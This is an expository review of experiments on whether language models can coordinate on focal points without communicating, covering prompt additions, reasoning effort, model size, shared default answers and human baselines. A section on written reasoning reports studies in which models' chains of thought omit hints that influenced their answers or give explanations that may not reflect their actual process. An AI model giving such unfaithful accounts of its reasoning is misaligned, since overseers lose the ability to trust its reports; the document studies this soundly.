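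*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several companies and generations. One of its six coordination games is a focal-point game, but it does not repeat the questions put to people. Sinishaw and colleagues point out that most experiments on coordination between language models let the players talk or learn from earlier rounds. This removes the problem that the lists pose, which is to match another player without either kind of help.

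Nobody appears to have published results on the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists for any of Anthropic's Claude models, or for the main models OpenAI and Google have released since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The detailed findings about Saturday night, Florida and 1979 come from open-weight models that are now well behind the best available.

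## Changing the prompt, the reasoning effort and the model size

Because a choice alone does not show how a model reached it, experimenters can learn more by changing the conditions and checking whether the choice changes. For instance, the models' switch to Ontario showed that they could find the odd one out, even though the plain prompt had not led them to choose it. Extra reasoning or a different partner may change a choice that depends on working out what the partner will do, but should not change one that comes from a fixed habit.

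### Three additions to the prompt

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the plain prompts for the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists.

- The saliency prompt recommended an option "entirely different from the others", for example one in a different category.
- The all-features prompt defined uniqueness, uniqueness complement, centrality and extremeness, and told the model to choose the only option that had one of these properties. If several options qualified, it was to prefer a unique one, then an extreme one, then a central one, and finally a unique complement.
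- The culture prompt placed the model in Nottingham or Amsterdam. Under "coordinate", it said that the model and its partner were both people from that city, and that the model should choose what both would like to do or obtain.

The paper's main text describes the saliency prompt as asking for the option most salient to humans. The wording in the appendix instead gives the model the rule "choose the odd one out", without mentioning humans or salience. The results therefore cannot show how well models work out for themselves what people find salient.

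The table gives the normalised index with each addition, and in brackets the change from the plain prompt.

| Questions | Addition | Llama, pick | Llama, coordinate | Qwen, pick | Qwen, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Saliency | 2.83 (+0.81) | 2.39 (+0.15) | 2.30 (+0.53) | 2.17 (+0.25) |
| | All-features | 2.23 (+0.21) | 2.17 (−0.07) | 1.90 (+0.13) | 2.08 (+0.16) |
| | Culture | 2.34 (+0.32) | 2.59 (+0.35) | 2.98 (+1.21) | 2.80 (+0.88) |
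| Nottingham | Saliency | 2.24 (+0.03) | 2.29 (−0.21) | 2.02 (+0.03) | 1.69 (−0.45) |
| | All-features | 1.87 (−0.34) | 2.05 (−0.45) | 1.74 (−0.25) | 1.77 (−0.37) |
| | Culture | 2.48 (+0.27) | 2.66 (+0.16) | 2.47 (+0.48) | 2.31 (+0.17) |

Many of these changes are so small that they could have come from randomly ordering each list three times. The clearest change is the culture prompt's effect on Qwen in Amsterdam. That prompt also produced the highest index under "coordinate" for both model families in both cities, above the human scores of 1.85 and 2.18.

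But the culture prompt raised agreement at least as much when the models had nobody to match. Its average effect was 0.57 under "pick" and 0.39 under "coordinate". On the list of times of the week, where nearly all the models now chose Saturday night, the index was 4.67 under "pick" and 4.74 under "coordinate". The prompt seems to have changed the models' default choices rather than how they took the partner into account. With any of the three additions, the instruction to match made no consistent difference. The index was higher under "coordinate" than under "pick" in six of the twelve comparisons and lower in the rest.

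The all-features prompt should have helped if both players could apply its ranking in the same way. They may not have been able to, because the same option can count as unique or as a unique complement. For example, Ontario ranks at the top if a player classifies it as the only Canadian place, but at the bottom if the player classifies it as the only place outside the United States.

### What else the culture prompt changed

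The partner is another language model in the plain "coordinate" prompt and a person from Nottingham or Amsterdam in the culture version. The culture version also gives the model a new identity and tells it what to base its choice on, so any of these changes could explain the higher index. A model that reasoned carefully about its partner would have good reason to answer differently for a person, but a model that merely followed the prompt's advice would also answer differently.

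The effect occurs in the "pick" version, which has no partner, so it does not require a new partner. But the "pick" results cannot be used to measure how much the new partner mattered under "coordinate". An experimenter could test this with two more prompts, one that names a human partner but gives no advice, and one that gives the advice but keeps the language model as the partner.

The index is also a poor measure of success for this prompt, because it records how often the models agreed with one another, although each was supposedly trying to match a person. Pooling GPT-oss-120B's answers with real people's is a little more informative. The loss of agreement under "coordinate" fell from 0.54 with the plain prompt to 0.09 with the culture prompt in Amsterdam, and from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham. This may mean that the model matched people more often, but the pool also contains pairs of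 the model's own answers, so the loss would shrink if the model merely agreed more with itself.

The culture prompt did not help with the list containing Florida, even though Aharon and colleagues say people often choose Florida because it is culturally prominent.

### Following advice to be different

The saliency prompt moved the models' answers to Ontario, but the models followed its advice least often when they had to match. The index for that list was 4.96 under "pick", 4.75 under "guess" and only 2.86 under "coordinate". An index of 2.86 means that two answers matched 57 per cent of the time, so no option can have received more than 76 per cent of the answers.

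This could mean that they were thinking about the partner. The prompt did not say whether the partner had received the same advice, and a player who expected an unadvised partner to choose the first option, or Florida, would have a reason to ignore the advice and choose the same. Alternatively, the prompt may have confused the models by recommending something different from the other options while also rewarding them for making the same choice as somebody else. Knowing what they chose instead of Ontario would help to decide between these explanations, but the index does not show this.

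The list of prizes shows a similar pattern. The saliency prompt raised the index above its plain-prompt level under all three instructions, to 4.13 under "pick" and 3.25 under the other two. But the most common answer became "win nothing", whereas people had matched on money. The models would have coordinated better with each other but still failed to match a person.

On the list with Ontario, the models' 2.86 was almost identical to people's 2.88, but people mostly chose Florida.

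### Reasoning for longer

GPT-oss has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which affect how much the model writes before it answers. Aharon and colleagues found no clear evidence that a higher setting improved matching, with or without the additions to the prompt. They also read the reasoning of GPT-oss-120B and found that longer reasoning often consisted of convoluted arguments that ended with choosing the first option.

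In level-k theory, any step beyond level 1 leaves the choice unchanged, so the theory does not predict that matching will keep improving with more reasoning. Flat scores would fit the theory if GPT-oss had already reached level 1 on its lowest reasoning setting. If that setting had kept the model at level 0, the theory would predict better matching on the higher settings.

Reasoning effort is an imperfect measure of levels. A model can use the extra text to consider the partner again, but also to find more features of the options. With the culture prompt and the high setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year, while people in Nottingham mostly guessed 2000. The model also chose red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour. In Bacharach's terms, the model had enlarged its frame with distinctions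 that a partner might not notice.

A game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* gives more direct evidence, because it includes a safe choice for players who doubt that they share a code. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal the animal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

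"On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well. If Bob reads the signal as Alice intended with probability p, and always guesses, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This exceeds the guaranteed 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. The table shows how often three models removed the wall when they played Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
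|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 went from always signalling to usually making sure. This is good evidence that reasoning can change how a model deals with uncertainty about its partner, though in this game the model gave up on a focal point rather than finding one. More effort seemed to hurt two smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 points on low effort to 0.86 on high. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower, but its results varied too much to draw a conclusion from the difference. The researchers say that with more effort these models were more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it.

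In the same game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials, but in only about 5 per cent when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Changing the partner in the culture prompt could therefore have had a large effect by itself.

### Size and family

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. Aharon and colleagues gave the lists to seven Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and thirteen Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They conclude that size has a consistent positive effect, but the gains they cite, higher payoffs and fewer missed equilibria, come from a bargaining game whose players have partly conflicting interests. In their written analysis, they identify no comparable trend on the lists.

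In other matching tasks, model size may determine whether reasoning helps. *Research update*, from the research blog tbaylabs, reports that written reasoning made Llama models with fewer than about 70 billion parameters worse at coordinating and larger ones better. With reasoning, the models outperformed a control condition only at about 405 billion parameters. These are older models, and the blog warns that some models reasoned even when they were not supposed to, which makes the comparison less clear.

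Bigger and newer models do not always do better in the cat and dog game. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time when it saw a dog. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not tell which one it was. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

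Players match more often on the lists when they all come from one model family, and Aharon and colleagues recommend this to anyone who can choose all the models. They attribute the improvement to answers varying little within a family. Better reasoning about the partner cannot explain it, because the prompt is the same regardless of the partner's family.

### The search for missing hikers

Aharon and colleagues also tested whether advice about focal points could help language models locate missing hikers. They used the records of 65 missing hikers that Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues (2022) had used in *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior* to model how lost people move. For each incident, a language model received a terrain map centred on either the hiker's last known location or the initial search location, and had to predict the coordinates where searchers found the hiker.

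The researchers compared a plain prompt with four that told the model to consider human movement and prominent features of the terrain, such as trails, streams and lakes. The model made three predictions per incident with each prompt. The best of the four reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all 65 incidents.

They then divided the incidents according to whether the hiker's final location was focal, meaning at or near a feature that would make it a plausible place to search. GPT-5.5 classed 36 incidents as focal, and on these the best prompt reduced the average error by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classed only 19 as focal, and on these the reduction was 203 metres. Both reductions were statistically significant, although the second would not be after a strict correction for testing four prompts.

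The models classified the incidents using maps that showed where the hiker was found. An incident counted as focal if that location was near a prominent feature. The prompts told the model to look near prominent features, so they could be expected to help on the focal incidents, where the hiker was already known to be near one. Judging from the overall average, the same prompt made predictions about 190 metres worse on the 29 incidents that GPT-5.5 classed as non-focal.

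A rescue team would not know in advance which kind of incident it faced. When the researchers asked the models to judge the maps without the final location, the models' answers barely separated the incidents. GPT-5.5 found enough prominent features to guide a search on all 65 maps, and Gemini did on 64.

A more basic problem is that a lost hiker is not trying to match anyone's choice. Schelling's husband and wife in the department store each choose a place because the other might choose it. Hikers who try to rescue themselves tend to follow instincts and rules of thumb, according to *Terrain-Informed UAV Path Planning for Mountain Search*. A hiker may follow a stream because it could lead to a road, without considering where anyone will search. Predicting the hiker's route is closer to what people did under "guess" than to matching a partner. The test can show whether a model predicts human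 movement, but not whether it can find a focal point with a partner.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasons models gave for their choices, such as 1979 being the only prime number, would show which kind of salience they had used if those reasons were accurate. Reading a model's reasoning might then be easier than inferring its methods from experiments like these.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares written reasoning to a person thinking out loud, which often gives some insight into how that person reasons. The main limitation of written reasoning as evidence is that it can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour, such as a model changing its answer because of a hint and then justifying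 the new answer on other grounds. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often 12 open-weight models mentioned hints that influenced them. Young gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, another model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 70 per cent of cases overall, and in 40 to 90 per cent for individual models. A 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, which Young followed closely, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, so these rates depend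 heavily on the method.

Young tested GPT-oss-120B, which also played the matching games. It acknowledged the hints 85 per cent of the time overall, but only 17 per cent when the hint was that it had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A simpler keyword count found acknowledgements in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. Aharon and colleagues were therefore right to focus on models whose full reasoning they could read.

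Another of Young's hints moved the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text. It would have been especially relevant to the matching games, but it changed fewer answers than any other hint, and Young left it out of his comparison of acknowledgement rates. The study therefore doesn't show how often models admit to choosing by position.

The question about salience also differs from what these studies tested. Young measured how often models left out a real influence. With 1979, the worry is that a model may have given a reason that had no influence on its choice. A model could mention every hint that affected it and still invent an argument about prime numbers.

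*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* expresses more confidence in written reasoning. The researchers found that the private reasoning of three open-weight models closely agreed with the explanations the models gave before each move, and concluded that the reasoning was faithful to the decision process. But the same model wrote both texts, so both could contain the same false explanation. Stronger evidence is that two of the models made much worse choices when the researchers turned their reasoning off. The reasoning evidently affected the choice, though this does not prove that the reason a model stated was the one that mattered.

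One failed game shows why readers should be cautious when a model appeals to a convention. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used "on" to mean cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 said the "natural convention" was that "on" meant dog. Both justifications sounded like appeals to a rule that both players could find, but the rules were incompatible.

A better test of a stated reason is to change the feature it refers to. In the original list of years, 1979 is both the only prime and the second-earliest year. If the list were 1985, 1986, 1987, 1988 and 2000, a model that had been looking for primes should choose 1987, the only prime, while one that favoured the second-earliest year should choose 1986, whatever reason it gave.

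## Shared habit or reasoning about the partner

If two models match only because they share habits, they should match just as often when they aren't rewarded for it, and they should keep matching when a prompt rewards them for giving different answers. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with open questions such as "name a city", where models can't match by picking the first option listed.

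Neither comparison alone can show whether models match through shared habit or by reasoning about their partner. A model may keep its default answer when rewarded for matching because that answer is already a good choice. Two copies of a model may also think carefully about how to differ and still give the same answer, because they think in the same way. It therefore helps to know which answers the models gave as well as how often they matched.

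### Five companies' models and 75 prompts

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment that made neither comparison. The author gave 75 short prompts, from "A number between 1 and 10" to "A surprising word", to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The author told each model that it was playing a coordination game with other AI models and would earn a point for each one that gave exactly the same answer.

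A model could earn up to 4 points per prompt, and the averages ran from 1.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.84 for GPT-5. The five models earned 644 points in total. Each match gave a point to both models, so there were 322 matches. Ten pairs each answered 75 prompts, so 750 matches were possible, and pairs matched 43 per cent of the time.

All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" to "A minor lake". Four answered "Springfield" to "A minor town in the USA". Four also gave the same unusual phrase, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a linguist's famous example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

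The models coordinated poorly on other prompts. Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model and "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others said dog or cat for the animal. Claude answered "None" to "The worst country", and the other four said North Korea. For "A random looking string", Grok gave a 36-character identifier. The choice had some logic, because the string is the example printed in a technical standard for such identifiers, but the other models were unlikely to choose it.

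Some models seem to have treated "A rich man" as a text to continue, giving answers such as "and a poor man". One reader suggested that the models had not understood the task. The author replied that the models' written reasoning showed they had understood it, and that they gave odd answers when they could find no obvious focal point.

Another reader objected that the matches looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". The author answered by quoting Claude's reasoning about the prompt "An island". Claude had described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point answer", although the prompt did not use that term. The quote shows that Claude recognised the type of problem, but not that this changed its answer. The author agreed that it would be interesting to see what the models would say if the prompt did not mention scoring or matching.

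### What models answer when nothing rewards a match

Other researchers later asked models some of the same questions without rewarding them for matching. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that when models chose a number from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. Five models that all say 7 in a coordination game are therefore giving the answer that most models give without the reward.

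Habits differ more between models when the range is larger. The most common favourite from 1 to 100 was 42, but 73 was the favourite in six of the 33 combinations, 47 in two and 37 in one. Bruckner (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly said 53. GPT-4o divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten such requests, including a favourite colour, a random city and a coin flip, in four languages. He turned off the models' reasoning, so the answers are close to a pure measure of primary salience. In a typical case, a model gave its most common answer 71 per cent of the time, so two copies of it would match at least half the time (0.71² = 0.50). Answers differed so much between models that Bruckner could use them to check which model a company was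 really providing.

Part of this uniformity comes from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared 15 models before and after that training, and all of them spread their choices less evenly across the numbers afterward.

Evidence on longer answers is harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to a series of open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if each model's answers resembled only its own. In the paper's best-known example, models had to write a metaphor about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

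Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the example with 15 newer models. They found many rare images and one dominant one, the river, which appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, 85 per cent used the river, so two such answers drawn at random would both use it 72 per cent of the time. But metaphors for time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

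Schaeffer and colleagues also object that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. When two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, the pair still passed the paper's similarity threshold between 20 and 32 per cent of the time. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after this correction. Nobody had asked people the same questions, so the study could not show that models are more alike than people are.

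In a preregistered experiment, Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve open questions. They tested three conditions, in which players chose freely, tried to match the other player's answer, or tried to give a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Players | Pick | Coordinate | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
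| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Two copies of a model agreed more often than two people did, by 44 percentage points when matching was not rewarded and by 41 points when it was. The models' whole advantage was therefore already in their default answers. The instruction to match raised agreement by 14 points for copies and 17 for people, so on this measure models responded to it about as much as people did.

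In the LessWrong experiment, models from different companies matched 43 per cent of the time when they were rewarded for it. That is between the 37 per cent that Ballestero and colleagues found without a reward and the 53 per cent they found with one. The models and questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the LessWrong matches would have happened without the reward.

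### Answers that changed

The models' choices changed more than the totals show. The number 1 made up 5.8 per cent of their answers when they chose freely and 78.8 per cent when they had to match. The letter E's share rose from 7.8 to 50.1 per cent. Tokyo was the most common city when models chose freely, and Paris when they had to match. Models that just repeated their defaults could not have produced these shifts.

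The models' move to 1 matches what Mehta and colleagues found with people in the 1990s. But when people in this experiment had to match, 33 per cent wrote 2 and only 22 per cent wrote 1, so the models' choices were much closer to the well-known earlier result than to those of the participants here. The models may have worked out that 1 is the smallest positive number, or they may have learned from texts about focal points that 1 is the usual answer.

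Looking for a better answer can also reduce agreement. When models chose freely, 67.6 per cent of their answers to a question about professional athletes were LeBron James. When they had to match, James fell to 37 per cent and the footballer Lionel Messi rose to 33.5 per cent. Two answers drawn at random from all 16 models would have matched at least 48 per cent of the time when the models chose freely, but only 29 per cent when they tried to match. Averaged over all twelve questions, Claude 4 Sonnet matched its own copies 89 per cent of the time when choosing freely and 79 per cent when trying to match. The instruction to match clearly affected its answers, but ignoring it would have produced more matches.

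The prompts for matching and differing included an instruction to "think thoroughly" that the free-choice prompt lacked, although Ballestero and colleagues describe the instructions as differing only in what they reward. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out no reasoning when choosing freely, so some of the changes may have come from thinking for longer. Longer thinking alone seems unlikely to have led so many models to the number 1, but a free-choice prompt with the same instruction would have settled the question.

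Ballestero and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the written reasoning. The share that used strategic reasoning, such as predicting what the other player would find obvious, was 68 points higher under the instruction to match than under free choice, but agreement rose by only 14 points. The reply in the LessWrong discussion relied on reasoning of this kind, which is risky because a model can write at length about its partner and then give much the same answer as it would under free choice.

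### Asking for different answers

When choosing freely, models matched their copies 58 per cent of the time on average. A model that only repeats its defaults would match just as often when told to differ, but the rate fell to 27 per cent, so the instruction had a large effect. Two people trying to differ gave the same answer only 4 per cent of the time.

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, is the exception that shows why this test is useful. Its copies agreed 92 per cent of the time when choosing freely, 92 per cent when told to match and 93 per cent when told to differ. A researcher who saw only the second figure would have ranked it the best coordinator of the 16 models. But the three figures together are almost exactly what would result if the copies simply gave their default answers whatever the instruction. At the other extreme, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 65 per cent of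 the time when choosing freely and 11 per cent when told to differ.

Most models avoided the popular answers but favoured the same unpopular ones. Q made up 33 per cent of the letters they gave, September 30 per cent of the months, teal 27 per cent of the colours, and Ulaanbaatar 17 per cent of the cities. A level-1 player would have avoided the likely answer and then chosen at random. The models' reasoning mostly described a search for something obscure instead, which led many of them to the same answers.

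The models had other answers available. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12 per cent of the time. The models could vary their choices more when a prompt told them how, but without such a prompt they mostly did not try, or did it badly.

Asking a model to predict its partner helps in some games and hurts in others. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model choose coloured balls at the same time without communicating. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one player chose it, and in the other, only if every player did.

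Predicting the partner's choice raised success when the players had to choose different balls. When they had to choose the same ball and one clearly stood out, predicting made no difference. If several balls stood out equally, copies of the model could predict different choices and fail to match. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the players had to match, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to differ. Yuan and colleagues point out that the predictions were most accurate where the players could have succeeded without them.

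Naming one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" helped only when a further prompt told the models to work out a division of labour from the scene and then take the part that fitted their role. With the names alone and random sampling turned off, pairs completed none of the games that required them to differ.

### Games played from a table of payoffs

Sinishaw and colleagues used payoff tables instead of words. They tested 13 models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played each game once, without communicating, and the prompt told each copy that the other player was running the same model. Each copy gave a probability for each of its two to ten actions.

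The score compares a, the two players' combined payoff, with three reference points. N is the combined payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, O is the best combined payoff in the table, and W is the worst. The score is

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N, and s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is less than N.

The score is therefore 1 for the best possible outcome (O), 0 for N and −1 for the worst (W). Suppose there are two actions and each player earns 1 for a match. Random choice gives a combined payoff of 1 on average, so N is 1, O is 2 and W is 0. Copies that match 90 per cent of the time earn a combined 1.8 on average and score 0.8.

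Most models scored above zero in the game that rewarded matching. In the game that rewarded differing, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. With two actions and equal payoffs, a score of −0.5 means the copies differed only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins. Larger open-weight models did not consistently outscore smaller ones.

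Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the copies' shared way of reasoning, which helps them match but prevents them from differing. They relate the success at matching to superrationality. Their explanation fits the small models but not GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored at least 0.86 at differing. When the payoffs in such a game are equal, two players who use the same probabilities differ most often if both choose evenly at random, and even then they cannot score above zero. Unequal payoffs relax this limit somewhat, but Luna's copies probably played different strategies, which would require something that distinguished one copy from the other.

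The most likely cue is each copy's role as Player 1 or Player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues say that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2. If each copy could tell from its prompt or the table which player it was, both could follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second". This would be the same solution people found when each could take the disc nearer to their own base.

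Success at matching is also ambiguous because the payoffs can make one option stand out. The researchers used uneven numbers to avoid ties, so one match could pay more than another. Two players can then match by choosing the largest payoff, without using a label or considering each other's habits. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a game in which players can match on a lever that pays slightly more (1.01) or on one marked with a big red arrow. When models had to write a program to play it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever.

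Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels between trials so that a preference for the first action would not be mistaken for coordination. This works fully only if the two copies see different rotations.

The results were weaker when the players formed two teams of two or three. In this version of the matching game, both teams earned more when their members split between the actions in similar proportions. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost, so these results cover only open-weight models. With two actions, the best score was 0.13, and eight of the eleven models scored below zero. With three actions, Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two leaders, fell from 0.13 to −0.12. A team of three can split between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten, so each player has more to predict.

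In every game, the prompt described the partner as the same model. No condition described a different partner, so the experiment cannot show that knowing the partner was a copy had any effect.

### Changing what the model knows about its partner

Ballestero and colleagues varied how they described the partner. Their main prompts described it as another language model, a second version as a person using an identical copy of the model, and a third as another person. The models' reasoning reflected these descriptions, but their rates of agreement barely changed. When the models were told to match, agreement rose by 1.7 points with the copy description and 0.9 with the person description. When they were told to differ, it fell by 2 points with the copy description and rose by 1.2 with the person description. None of these average effects was statistically significant, but models without built-in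 reasoning became significantly better at differing when told that the partner was using a copy.

The small changes do not prove that the models ignored the partner, because the researchers measured agreement between copies given the same description. If every copy switched from Paris to New York when told its partner was a person, agreement would stay the same. Comparing the models' answers with people's answers would show whether the models had adapted to a human partner.

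In the game with the cat, the dog and the removable wall, the description of the partner mattered a great deal. Like GPT-5.2, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think became more willing to trust a signal once they knew their partner was a copy. They had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time when they saw a dog, but with a copy they did so only about 50 per cent of the time. Trusting the signal would have been reasonable if the copies had shared a code, but they did not, and coordination became worse. GPT-5.2, for example, now nearly always turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* concludes that the models behaved as if they had a consistent idea of the natural convention, when they had none.

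These models responded to information about the partner, so habit alone cannot explain their choices. They wrongly reasoned that identical players must already agree on a rule.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) varied what the partner knew. When both players had the same information, weaker models often matched by using shortcuts, without thinking about the partner. These shortcuts worked poorly when the partner knew less or knew something different. Prompting the weaker models to reason about the partner did not solve the problem, because their reasoning often contradicted what the prompt said about the partner's knowledge. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently avoided this. Matching experiments usually pair two copies of a model with identical prompts, which is therefore the arrangement least likely to reveal whether the model can take a partner's point of view.

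### Forty copies and one identifier

Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* tests free choice, matching and differing in one experiment on a single Claude model. Artificial Wasteland is a website built by copies of Claude that share no memory and have one rule for dividing up work, which is to diverge. On one night in November 2026, the project asked seven questions of 320 new copies, in eight groups of forty. The copies could not communicate, and each group received different instructions. The project recorded its predictions before starting and published every answer.

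Forty answers per group are enough to show large differences between the instructions. But the experiment used one model and one wording for each instruction, so the exact results may not carry over to other models or prompts. The table shows the answers to a request for a whole number from 1 to 100.

| Instruction | Most common answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely | 37 (all 40) | 1 |
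| Match | 42 (37 copies), 50 (3) | 2 |
| Differ | 60 (18), 76 (5) | 14 |
| Differ, after a warning that every copy has the same surroundings | 58 (9), 86 (9), 61 (6) | 14 |
| Differ, using a token unique to each copy | none more than twice | 32 |
| Differ, after receiving a name | none more than 3 times | 35 |
| Differ, after receiving a list in shuffled order | none more than 3 times | 31 |
| Differ, with tools available | none more than 4 times | 33 |

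Forty rolls of a hundred-sided die would give about 33 different numbers on average.

The copies matched every time when they had no reason to match. When they tried to match, nearly all of them switched to 42, but three chose 50, which lowered the match rate to 86 per cent. The instruction changed every copy's choice, but the index alone shows only a slight drop in matching.

One copy explained that it had chosen the answers "this model most typically gives when asked cold", which it took to be 7, 42 and Paris. The copies in the first group had actually said 7, 37 and, in 39 cases out of 40, Lisbon. The copy was wrong about two of the model's three habits, yet all 40 copies in the matching group said 7 and Paris, and 37 of the 40 said 42. Lewis had described the possibility of matching through a shared but mistaken expectation. If the copy gave an accurate account of how it chose, the copies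 were following secondary salience.

Most copies in the group that had to differ avoided relying on their own preferences and looked for a source of randomness instead. They calculated a number by hand from a session identifier, a string of characters that labels a working session, which they found in the material surrounding the prompt. But every copy had received the same identifier, and 18 of them arrived at 60. Two copies from this group would have matched about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if they had chosen at random.

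These copies had taken the others into account, since they abandoned 37 and tried to randomise. They failed because they chose the same source of randomness and many used it in the same way. Because they were warned that their surroundings were shared, they avoided the obvious calculation, but many made the same adjustment, and 18 ended up on either 58 or 86.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes the general problem that players with the same strategy and information cannot reliably act differently without some randomness. Sampling supplies little randomness when a model gives one answer almost every time. Copies in the last four groups had better ways to differ. A private token or a shuffled list differed from one copy to the next, and a computer command could generate a new random number for each copy. A name worked just as well, although nobody had told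 the copies to use it. The forty copies that received a name gave 35 different numbers.

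## When the players prefer different matches

In most of the games so far, the players did not care which option they matched on, but people often do. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) suppose that the wife in Schelling's department store example would rather meet at the travel agency and the husband in the sports section. Each would still rather meet at the other's preferred place than not meet. Economists call this kind of game a battle of the sexes.

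A salient label points both players to the same option. Unequal payoffs add a second cue, the match that pays each player most, which points them to different options. The players fail to match if both choose their own favourite, and also if each chooses the other's.

Schelling thought that people would accept a focal point that favoured the other player, because without one they would probably get nothing. He wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". If he was right, a salient label should help players match almost as well when their payoffs differ slightly as when they are equal.

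### A difference of ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this in *The Power of Focal Points is Limited*. In an unpaid pilot, participants imagined playing with a University of Chicago student. Each player had to choose between the then world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, each would receive $100 for a match. In the unequal versions, Player 2 would receive slightly more for matching on the Sears Tower, and Player 1 slightly more for matching on the AT&T Building.

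In a second experiment, students in a class chose between X and Y for real money. X was the more salient label. Player 2 earned more from a match on X, and Player 1 earned more from a match on Y.

The table gives the choices as reported in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey that Crawford co-wrote. The last column is calculated from the shares, and would be 50 per cent if the players chose by tossing a coin.

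| Labels | Payoffs for a match | Player 1 chose Sears or X | Player 2 chose Sears or X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscrapers | $100 each | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| | $100 and $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| | $100 and $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X and Y | $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| | $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| | $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| | $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

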